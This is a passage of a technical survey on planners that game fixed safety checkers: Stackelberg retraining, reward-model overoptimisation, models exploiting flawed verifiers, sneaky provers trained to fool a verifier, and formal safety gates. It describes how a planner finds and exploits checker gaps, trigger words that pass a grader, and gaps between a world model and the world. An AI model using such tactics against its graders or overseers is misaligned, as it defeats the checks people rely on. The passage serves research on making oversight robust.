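In the worked example with $k=1$, the planner can pad drafts by up to 2 points, drafts below 5 are unsafe, and a threshold of 7 makes no errors. Suppose the designer doesn't know $k$, starts with a threshold of 5, and retrains every week. Scores come in tenths. At the end of each week, the designer learns which plans were safe and picks the threshold that would have made the fewest errors on the scores as submitted.

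1. In the first week, the planner raises every draft between 3 and 5 to exactly 5. Nearly all the plans at 5 are therefore unsafe and all the plans above it are safe, so the designer moves the threshold to 5.1.
2. The planner now raises drafts to 5.1. The group at the threshold is still mostly unsafe, so the designer moves to 5.2, and so on.
3. As the threshold rises, this group includes more safe drafts that the planner had to pad. At 6, half of the group is safe. Rejecting the group would cause as many errors as accepting it, so the designer stops.

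The checker still accepts the unsafe drafts between 4 and 5, which are 10% of all plans. The designer would never try a threshold of 7, because it would wrongly reject 20% of all plans if the planner kept submitting what it submits under a threshold of 6. To see that 7 is better, the designer has to predict how the planner would respond to it, as the leader in a Stackelberg game does.

Retraining can also cycle. In the earlier example with one privacy test and one spending test, leaking records is worth 3 to the planner and overspending is worth 1. Suppose the designer always runs the test that would have caught the most harm in the last round. While the checker tests privacy, the planner overspends, so the designer switches to the spending test. The planner then leaks records, and the designer switches back. The planner gains 2 per round on average, compared with 1 if the designer had always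 kept the privacy test. Training on all past rounds instead of only the latest lowers the average to 1.5, which is still more than the planner would gain without retraining.

### Who moves faster

These examples assume that the planner responds fully before the designer retrains. Zrnic and colleagues show that the side that adapts more slowly is in effect the leader, as in their spam filter example, so a designer who retrains fast enough becomes the follower. They call such a designer reactive, and call a designer proactive if it changes its model more slowly than its subjects adapt.

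In a zero-sum game, moving second is never worse than moving first, because the second player can respond to what the first has done. Strategic classification isn't zero-sum, so this guarantee doesn't apply, and Zrnic and colleagues worked out who gains in two standard learning problems.

In the simpler model, an institution predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features. Suppose there is one feature, with a true weight of 1. Every subject wants a high prediction and can raise the feature by up to 2 units without changing the outcome. The results then give these figures.

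| | Institution leads | Subjects lead |
|---|---|---|
| How far subjects raise the feature | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the institution gives it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Institution's loss, beyond unavoidable noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Average rise in a subject's prediction | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Both sides do better when the subjects lead. If the institution leads, subjects raise the feature as far as they can whatever its weight, so the institution gives it very little weight. If the subjects lead, they know that the institution will retrain on whatever they do, and that raising the feature by 2 would make it nearly worthless to them, so they stop at 1. When subjects can raise the feature by at most 1 unit, the order makes no difference.

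The size of the benefit depends on the model. The prediction rule has no constant term. If it had one, the institution could subtract a change that everybody makes. But Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard classifier, when only the subjects who should be rejected can alter their features. In that setting, neither side is ever worse off when the subjects lead. In their simulations, both sides were clearly better off when subjects could alter their features a lot and few deserved acceptance.

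A planner will hold back in this way only if it anticipates retraining. One that learns over many rounds might do so if heavy padding regularly leads to a stricter checker, but one that searches afresh for each task has no reason to. Retraining may also be too slow, because the robot planners that exploited frozen world models did so within a single search of 30 rounds. A designer who retrains every night is still the leader all day, so the planner faces a succession of fixed checkers.

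A planner that leads can also steer the retraining. Zrnic and colleagues describe drivers on ride-sharing platforms who log off together so that the pricing algorithm registers a shortage, then log back on once fares rise. A planner could submit harmless plans that contain a suspicious feature until the retrained checker stops treating the feature as a warning, then include that feature in a harmful plan.

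### A robot's policy and its world model as two players

Rajeswaran and colleagues apply the same idea to a robot that learns a world model while it learns to act. The policy, which is the rule that chooses the robot's actions, is one player. The world model is the other. Their objectives are

$$\text{Policy: }\ \max_{\pi}\ J(\pi,\hat M)\qquad\qquad \text{Model: }\ \min_{\hat M}\ \ell(\hat M,\mu^{\pi})$$

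Here $J(\pi,\hat M)$ is the return that model $\hat M$ predicts for policy $\pi$, and $\mu^\pi$ describes the states and actions that occur when the robot follows $\pi$ in the real world. The model's loss $\ell$ is its average prediction error on those states and actions. The policy therefore corresponds to a planner that optimises against the checker, and the model corresponds to a checker that retrains on the results.

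Suppose neither player can improve much. The policy is within $\epsilon_\pi$ of the best return available in the model, and the model's error on the policy's own data is at most $\epsilon_M$ at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $g$, the policy's real return then falls short of the best possible one by at most

$$\epsilon_\pi\ +\ \frac{2g\sqrt{\epsilon_M}}{(1-g)^2}\ +\ \frac{2}{1-g}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\mu^{*}_{M},\,\mu^{*}_{\hat M}\big)$$

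The term $\epsilon_\pi$ comes from imperfect planning, and more computation reduces it. The middle term comes from the model's error on what the robot actually does, and more data reduce it. It resembles the simulation lemma, but the model no longer has to be accurate everywhere. The last term again uses TV to measure the gap between where the best policy would really take the robot and where the model predicts it would go.

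Data from the robot's current policy don't directly reduce the last term. Suppose a warehouse model wrongly predicts that a short corridor is blocked. The robot never tries the corridor, so no data contradict the model, and neither player has a reason to change. If the model wrongly predicts that a wet ramp is safe, the robot uses the ramp and slips, and the resulting data correct the model. Retraining on a planner's own plans therefore tends to remove errors that make bad plans look good but leave those that make good plans look bad. This is safer than the reverse, but someone has to run the bad plan to correct the checker.

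The bound is loose. With $g=0.99$ and a maximum return of 100, the middle term stays below 10 only if $\epsilon_M$ is below about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$.

### Letting one player move slowly

Rajeswaran and colleagues compared four ways to train the two players on simulated robots. In their Stackelberg versions, the leader takes small steps and the follower responds almost fully to each one.

| Method | Policy's update | Model's update | What happened |
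|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous small steps | Small | Small | Learned, but much more slowly and with large swings |
| Simultaneous best responses | Full | Full | No consistent progress |
| Policy as leader | Small step, after the model's update | Full refit to recent data | Steady, and the fastest |
| Model as leader | Full optimisation in the current model | Small change, after new data arrive | Steady |

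The tasks included turning an object with a three-fingered claw and repositioning a pen in a robot hand with 24 joints. Each method ran five times from different random starts. Rajeswaran and colleagues say simultaneous best responses failed because the policy and the model both changed a lot. Large policy changes take the robot to places where the model has no data, and large model changes give the policy a new target before it has adjusted to the old one.

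The padding example shows why small steps can help. Suppose the planner pads less when the correction is larger, with $e=-1.5$. If the designer sets the correction to the latest average each time, its values are 0, 1, $-0.5$, 1.75, $-1.63$, and the swings keep growing. Moving only halfway to the latest average gives 0, 0.5, 0.38, 0.41, and the correction settles at 0.4. With $e=1.5$, the correction keeps moving in one direction, and small steps only slow it down.

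Both Stackelberg versions are simplified. The leader adjusts to the follower's latest response, whereas a true Stackelberg leader would account for how the follower will respond to the step it is taking.

The better choice of leader depends on what changes. When the researchers altered the length of a robot's forearm partway through training, the version with the policy as leader recovered faster because its model quickly forgot the old arm. When they moved the goals instead, the version led by the model recovered faster because its model had learned from all the earlier data and was accurate over a wider area.

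A safety checker would probably work better with the slowly changing model. The planner is likely to receive new tasks, and a checker that refits only to recent plans may stop catching an old trick once the planner stops using it, as in the cycle between the privacy and spending tests. But a model that changes slowly gives the planner more time to exploit each error.

### A world model that assumes the worst

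All these methods need fresh data from the real robot. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the world model without any. They have only a fixed set of recordings. The usual approach is to fit a world model to the recordings, freeze it and train a policy inside it. In their method, ROMBRL, the policy leads and the world model responds by becoming as unfavourable to the policy as the recordings allow:

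$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\hat M\in\Phi}\ J(\pi,\hat M)$$

The set $\Phi$ contains every model whose predictions on the recorded actions differ from those of the best-fitting model by an average KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$. If the recordings don't show whether a ramp is slippery, some models in the set will predict a fall, and a policy that relies on the ramp will score badly. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's minimax method handles unknown gaming costs in the same way.

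Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds if the true world is in $\Phi$. Leaving aside an error from having limited data, ROMBRL's policy falls short of any rival policy by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-g)^2}\,\sqrt{4\epsilon}$$

where $C$ measures how well the recordings cover the places the rival would go. If they leave out somewhere important, $C$ can be infinite and the guarantee says nothing. With good coverage ($C=1$), $g=0.99$ and $\epsilon$ equal to one millionth, the shortfall could be as much as 20 out of 100.

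ROMBRL also corrects the simplification in Rajeswaran and colleagues' algorithms. Each policy update accounts for how the model will respond and how tightly the limit on $\Phi$ will then bind. The model learns fastest and the policy slowest. On one simulated walking task, a version that simply alternated between updating the policy and the model did worst. Accounting for the model's response alone helped only slightly, but accounting for the limit as well helped a lot.

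The main test used 12 simulated robot tasks and added 5% random noise to the robots' movements after training. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. ROMBRL averaged 77.7. MOBILE, the best of eight competing methods, doesn't adapt its world model to the policy and averaged 70.7. RAMBO, an earlier method that also adapts the model against the policy but alternates between updating the two, averaged 55.8. The table shows the results on nine of these tasks, with and without noise.

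| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL loses about three points in the familiar environment but keeps its score in a slightly different one. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on three tasks in a fusion reactor simulator, where the policy has to keep the plasma close to a target. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for the next best method, which had no world model, and 167.6 for RAMBO.

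These averages come from three random starts per method. The gaps between methods are wide, but the paper wrongly treats a large effect size as proof of statistical significance. More importantly for a plan checker, the noise was random, not chosen to exploit the policy's weak points. The best value of $\epsilon$ also depended on the size of the disturbance, which a designer may not know in advance.

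The approach doesn't require a world model. In *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning* (Zhou and Qu, 2023), the policy leads, and the follower estimates the total reward that the policy will earn, choosing a low estimate that is still roughly consistent with the recordings.

A plan checker built this way would accept a plan only if it were safe in every world model that the data allow. Like Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's method, it fails when all the candidate models have the same gap. For example, if every model treats the supplier's two names as separate firms, the split order still passes. Pessimism also adds no information, so the checker will keep rejecting safe plans of kinds that the recordings don't cover.

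### Where the outcomes come from

A designer who retrains the checker, like one who learns the gaming cost over repeated rounds, needs to know what happened when plans ran. In the weekly example, getting this information requires letting unsafe plans run. With 100 plans a week, about 155 unsafe ones run during the ten weeks the threshold takes to rise from 5 to 6, and 10 run each week after that.

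Rare harms take longer to learn from. If one accepted plan in 10,000 causes serious damage, the designer needs about 30,000 executed plans for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The planner may have changed its behavior several times by then. Some outcomes, such as a borrower's default, also take months to appear, and this delay makes the checker adapt more slowly than the planner however often the designer retrains it.

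The checker's decisions also limit the data, because it blocks the plans it rejects and the designer never learns which of them were safe. Letting a random few of them run would fill this gap, but it is reasonable only where people can undo the harm. Elsewhere, the designer has to rely on a simulator, a human reviewer or another model to judge the plans instead of observing the real outcome, and the planner then gains by finding plans that this judge gets wrong.

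## Language models optimised against a learned grader

Developers of language models ask people to choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then optimise the language model for high scores from the reward model. The language model is the planner, and the reward model is a checker that gives a score instead of a yes or no. The checker is fixed if the developers don't retrain it during this optimisation.

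### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Using people would have required a very large number of judgements, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to supply the true score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller graders, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to supply the proxy score. They set the mean of the starting model's true scores to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

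They optimised against the graders in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the starting model's answers. For best-of-$n$, this is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true score:

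$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the grader and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much optimisation improves the answers at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the grader's errors undo the gain. Under best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

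Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.15. Best-of-$n$ then works best with about 150 candidates, which raise the true reward by 0.6. If a better grader lowers $\beta$ to 0.1, the best choice is about 22,000 candidates, which raise it by 0.9. With the first grader, 22,000 candidates would raise the true reward by only 0.45, although the proxy score would be higher than with 150.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

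$\beta$ fell smoothly as the number of parameters in the grader grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, graders of every size did little better than chance, and above that number more data helped all of them. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't.

As in the earlier bell-curve example, random noise in the proxy score would make selection less effective but would never lower the true score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers so unlike the grader's training data that its scores stop tracking quality.

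The smooth curves are averages over many questions. Gao and colleagues print one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with the answers a small grader chose. From 10 candidates it chose a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. From 100 it chose an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of $-0.34$. From 30,000 it chose a pothole, which had a true score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The "true" score comes from a larger model that also makes mistakes, so the experiment measures how far the small model departs from the larger one.

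### What later studies confirm and change

The models of 2022 were much weaker than today's, but later studies have repeatedly found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied it in methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The fall can also come early. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that selecting from more than 16 candidates made answers worse when a quarter of the labels were wrong, which is about how often real annotators disagree.

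*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three alternatives to a rise followed by a fall in the true score: it can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall at first and then recover. A designer who sees an early improvement can't tell from that alone whether the true score will keep rising or later fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the original work, which had found no clean formula for the effect of data. They repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true score, graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 questions. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The gain at the peak followed

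$$a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For the smallest grader, $\ln M$ fitted about as well. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. By the first formula, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add only about three quarters as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on what any optimisation can achieve. Suppose the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one question. With a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain is at most

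$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term limits the gain because a policy close to its starting point can't select very strongly. The second limits it because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Once $K$ passes $\ln(1+2pM)$, further optimisation can't help, so for best-of-$n$ the useful number of candidates grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

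This theory explains why the gains stop but not why the true score falls. The ideal grader in the proof gives an average score to any answer it has no information about, so the search does not favour such answers. A real grader may give them very high scores. The experiments used only selection and a simulated form of reinforcement learning, and did not train a language model against these graders.

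It is less clear whether a more capable planner does more damage. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this comparison covers only two sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy scores and lower true scores. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can manipulate the grader deliberately.

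### One unsafe plan in a thousand

A plan checker that only passes or fails plans gives the planner no graded score to increase. The planner can still keep submitting plans, and the effect depends on which plans it submits and how it chooses among those that pass.

If the checker accepts 0.1% of unsafe plans and the planner submits only unsafe plans, the chance that the checker accepts at least one in 1,000 independent tries is about 63%. The chance is about the same for 100 tries at a 1% acceptance rate.

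Suppose the planner has no preference for unsafe plans, and 10% of its drafts happen to be unsafe. The checker accepts 90% of safe plans and 0.1% of unsafe ones. The planner submits independent drafts until one passes, then runs it. Each try has a 0.01% chance of producing an unsafe plan that passes and an 81% chance of producing a safe plan that passes, so the planner runs an unsafe plan about once in 8,100 tasks. Because the drafts are independent, this ratio is the same on every try. Retries change how long the planner takes but not the share of accepted plans that are unsafe.

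The share of accepted plans that are unsafe depends heavily on the mix of drafts. If 99.9% of drafts were unsafe, more than half of the accepted plans would be too. When a task has no safe solution, every draft for it is unsafe even if the planner has not changed, and the figure of 63% applies again. A limit on retries matters most for such tasks and for planners that learn from each rejection.

Ranking the drafts by score can make the planner run unsafe plans more often, even if the mix of drafts stays the same. Suppose the planner again writes $n$ drafts and runs the one with the highest score. If wrongly accepted plans get the same range of scores as safe ones, the top plan is still unsafe only once in 8,100 tasks. But if the errors that let a plan through also give it a higher score than any safe plan, the planner runs an unsafe plan whenever at least one draft is wrongly accepted. The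 chance of this is 1% with 100 drafts, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

Real checkers probably fall between these two cases. The tornado answer beat 99 others because the grader had overrated it, and the robot planners likewise settled on plans that the world model had misjudged. A designer with a scored checker could therefore show the planner only whether each plan passed, and run the first one that did. This would lose the improvement from moderate selection, which was considerable in all of these studies.

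The counting is also valid only if errors are scattered at random. If they all occur on plans of one recognisable kind, as the warehouse model's error occurred on the wet ramp, a planner that learns to write such plans will succeed every time.

### Training against checkers that make mistakes

Recent work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often draws this distinction between random and patterned errors. In this method, a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing the final number with an answer key, and the language model learns from the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such checks and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

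Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the case of random errors. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, then under the common training method they study, it changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive while the model gives both right and wrong answers, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. A poor checker that accepts 10% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones still teaches the model to be right, though slowly. A checker that accepts 99% of correct answers and every wrong one teaches it to be wrong. Their experiments on writing Python programs showed the same switch when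 $J$ crossed zero.

Results from real training are less consistent. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, against 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

If the designer knows the checker's error rates, training can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections, one of which needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. But a fixed rate doesn't describe errors that the model can learn to cause.

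Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models on sums with decimals. A program can check every answer to these sums exactly, and the researchers altered it to make particular mistakes.

| Planted error | What happened to the model's real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes in either direction, at 20% or 50% | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
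| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stopped improving below its normal level |
| Accepts anything containing a certain word | Stopped improving or collapsed, depending on the word |

The model avoided the format error by changing its format, without losing accuracy. When the checker accepted near misses, by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

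The two words had different effects. One fitted naturally into a normal answer, and the model added it and otherwise reasoned mostly as before. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under an exact checker. The other word belonged to a different style of answer, in which the model stopped doing the arithmetic, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. A run that ends this way can start with a very low false acceptance rate, because the model hardly ever uses the word until training rewards it.

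A trick answer that the grader wrongly accepted only half the time did no such harm. Gupta and Joshi explain that the trick gave too little advantage over an ordinary answer. This is some evidence for randomising a check during training, but the result probably depends on the task. If ordinary answers had passed less than half the time, the trick might have been worth learning.

Natural errors in a grader can be harmless or can ruin training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which incomplete software tests raised the training score by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with a language model as the judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into answers with no content. The runs differed only in their random starting points, so a designer who tried the judge once might easily have seen it work.

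Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar problem in finished models. The task was to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the output labelled the examples correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed the labels instead of finding a rule, while models trained in other ways didn't. A gap in a checker can therefore affect a planner's behaviour after training has ended.

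Measurements of a checker made before training also become out of date. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They also report that nine leading language models used as judges were about as informative as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Adding judges to a plan checker may therefore help less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

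Someone has to check real outcomes to catch a model gaming its grader. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some of the answers during training and using the results to correct the model's updates, and gives conditions under which doing so reduces gaming and improves correctness. The designer of a fixed checker could audit in the same way, but could use the results to change only the planner.

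### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a language model to fool a grader. The grader, called the verifier, is a small language model that reads a worked solution to a school mathematics problem and scores how likely it is to be correct. A much larger model, called the prover, writes the solutions. Its instructions tell it to be helpful half the time and sneaky the other half. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when told to be helpful, and with wrong solutions when told to be sneaky.

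Training runs in rounds.

1. The researchers train a new verifier, starting from the same initial model each time, on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover against it in both roles.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's data and begin the next round.

The training aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover always produces a correct solution that the verifier accepts. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could produce. The paper proves that a verifier and a helpful prover have both properties exactly when they form part of a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to that solution, and the verifier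 would have done better to commit to a different strategy.

The theorem allows the prover to produce any solution, and its proof assumes that some verifier makes no errors. With a small verifier that can't follow certain arguments, there may be no such equilibrium, so the result describes the goal of training but doesn't show that training will reach it.

In practice, the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers against the verifier from each round, and the number of training steps the attackers needed generally rose from round to round. With a verifier one hundredth the size of the prover, measured by training compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. With a verifier one thousandth the size, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until the fifth and last round.

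Training was unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't follow the solutions and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They say that poor settings might also explain these failures.

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether the solutions were easier for people to check. When they trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. In the main experiment, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. However,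 the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax.

The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. It comes from a pilot study of 10 people, who did worse at judging its solutions in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that learning or tiredness may have affected the results. If the effect is real, the bad plans that get past an automatic checker would also be the ones a human reviewer is most likely to miss.

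To avoid the legibility tax, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check. This kept the system's accuracy and made the solutions easier to read, but nobody has yet measured the improvement with human judges. In planning, a planner would produce the best plan it can and a translator would explain it to the checker. The checker would then need some way to confirm that the translation describes the plan that will run.

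Other work replaces the trained verifier with a procedure backed by a mathematical proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols in which a weak verifier checks a long computation by a single untrusted AI system. The protocols require the verifier to know what computation the system should perform, and they have not yet been tested experimentally. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) relies on the developer's ability to return the AI system to an earlier state. The verifier can then ask a different question from the same point, and the system presumably has no memory of the first one. Rewinding thus removes the advantage that a planner gains over a fixed checker by remembering its rejections.

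### The followers in these experiments

In all of these experiments the grader commits first and the language model responds, at least within each round, but the responses differ considerably.

| Experiment | Follower | What limits the gaming | How quality changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, best-of-$n$ | A search with no aims | The number of candidates | Smooth rise, then smooth fall |
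| Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning | A model trained on the proxy score | The number of training steps | Smooth rise, then smooth fall |
| Rad and colleagues | A model trained on random errors | The errors have no pattern to exploit | Learning turns into collapse when $J$ crosses zero |
| Egashira and colleagues | A model trained on patterned errors | How rarely the trick appears at first, and how little it adds to the reward | Delay, plateau or collapse |
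| Kirchner and colleagues, sneaky prover | An adversary that gains from convincing wrong answers | The training steps needed to fool the verifier | Wrong answers gradually become as convincing as right ones |

None of these followers has a gaming cost like that of the spammers in Hardt and colleagues' model. The language model that stopped doing arithmetic lost nearly all of its accuracy, but this hurt only the designer, because the checker still gave the model the full reward.

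The nearest substitute for the manipulation cost in strategic classification is the distance from the starting model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, each extra nat of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many candidates. In reinforcement learning, the sampling needed grows much more slowly with distance, because each step starts from the model that the last one produced. Limiting the number of plans a planner may submit therefore does little to constrain one that has already trained against the same checker.

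A developer can also subtract a penalty for distance from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance, the true score was no better than without the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on their settings. In strategic classification, making gaming harder lets the designer separate good subjects from bad ones more accurately, but here the penalty only made the planner stop sooner.

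Distance from the starting model is also a poor measure of harm. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can move far in directions unrelated to the score, and that a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. A planner that stays close to its starting point on average could still behave quite differently on the few tasks where the checker has a gap.

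## A formal safety gate for AI plans

Learned graders make errors, and a planner that trains or searches against a learned grader can often find them. Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace such graders with proofs, at least for AI systems that could do serious harm. In their framework, guaranteed safe AI, a plan runs only if a verifier can prove that it meets the safety specification, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

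### What the gate has to prove

In their formal definition, a world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns one or more probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification gives each plan $\pi$ a value $\psi(\pi,m)$ between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the plan hurts nobody if $m$ is right. The verifier calculates this value, or a range that contains it. If $\delta$ is the largest acceptable probability of harm, the gate opens only when the verifier has shown that

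$$1-\psi(\pi,m)\le\delta$$

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained black-box simulator, through models that human experts have audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from a pool of human judges to an encoding of everything that people want. Of eleven levels of verifier, they consider only the top three strong enough. The lowest of these can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered, and the highest produces a proof short enough for a person to read. On these scales, the robots' frozen world models are near the bottom, and Soteria's hand-written policy rules are near the middle.

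Checking a formal proof is easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so an untrusted AI system can search for the proof and people need to trust only the short program that checks it.

### Where the work stands in 2026

Dalrymple was the first to lead a £59 million programme on these ideas at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In 2024 the programme set out to show that AI could run things like power grids under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper of this kind. The new director, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026, which says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more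 resilient.

ARIA has also redirected its funding. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency cancelled a competition to train specialised AI systems because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

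ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and feedback comes faster. Software is also easier to prove things about than most of the physical world, because the rules of a programming language define exactly what a program will do. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. A gate that checks an AI system's plans for acting on the physical world seems further off than it did in 2024.

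### A valid proof about the wrong world

The purchasing agent's split order would get past a gate that demands proofs. If the world model treats the firm's two trading names as two suppliers, the verifier can correctly prove that neither receives more than £10,000, even though the firm receives £14,000. A better verifier would not prevent this, because the error is in the world model.

If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof, and the specification says what the designer intended, a plan that is unsafe in the world can pass only if it is safe in the model. This removes several of the earlier problems. The planner can't get a plan accepted by wording it persuasively, and submitting the same plan again gets the same answer. Kirchner and colleagues tried to train a verifier that no prover could fool, whereas a sound proof checker has this property by construction.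 Dalrymple argues in ARIA's interview that a proof has to cover every case, so a system that writes code has much less room for tricks than it does against a finite set of tests.

The results about best responses still apply to gaps between the model and the world. A planner that gains from an unsafe plan will look among the versions that the model gets wrong for the one that keeps the most of that gain. Retries still help the planner, and random checks still don't help against a gap that no test covers.

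Raising the threshold, Hardt and colleagues' main defence, corresponds here to lowering $\delta$. In the purchasing example, the model assigns the split order zero probability of breaking the limit, so the order passes whether $\delta$ is 1% or one in a billion. A stricter $\delta$ blocks only plans to which the model assigns some risk.

Attackers have found gaps of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised some formally verified systems by targeting physical properties of the hardware that were only assumed in the proofs. Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, people will have to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

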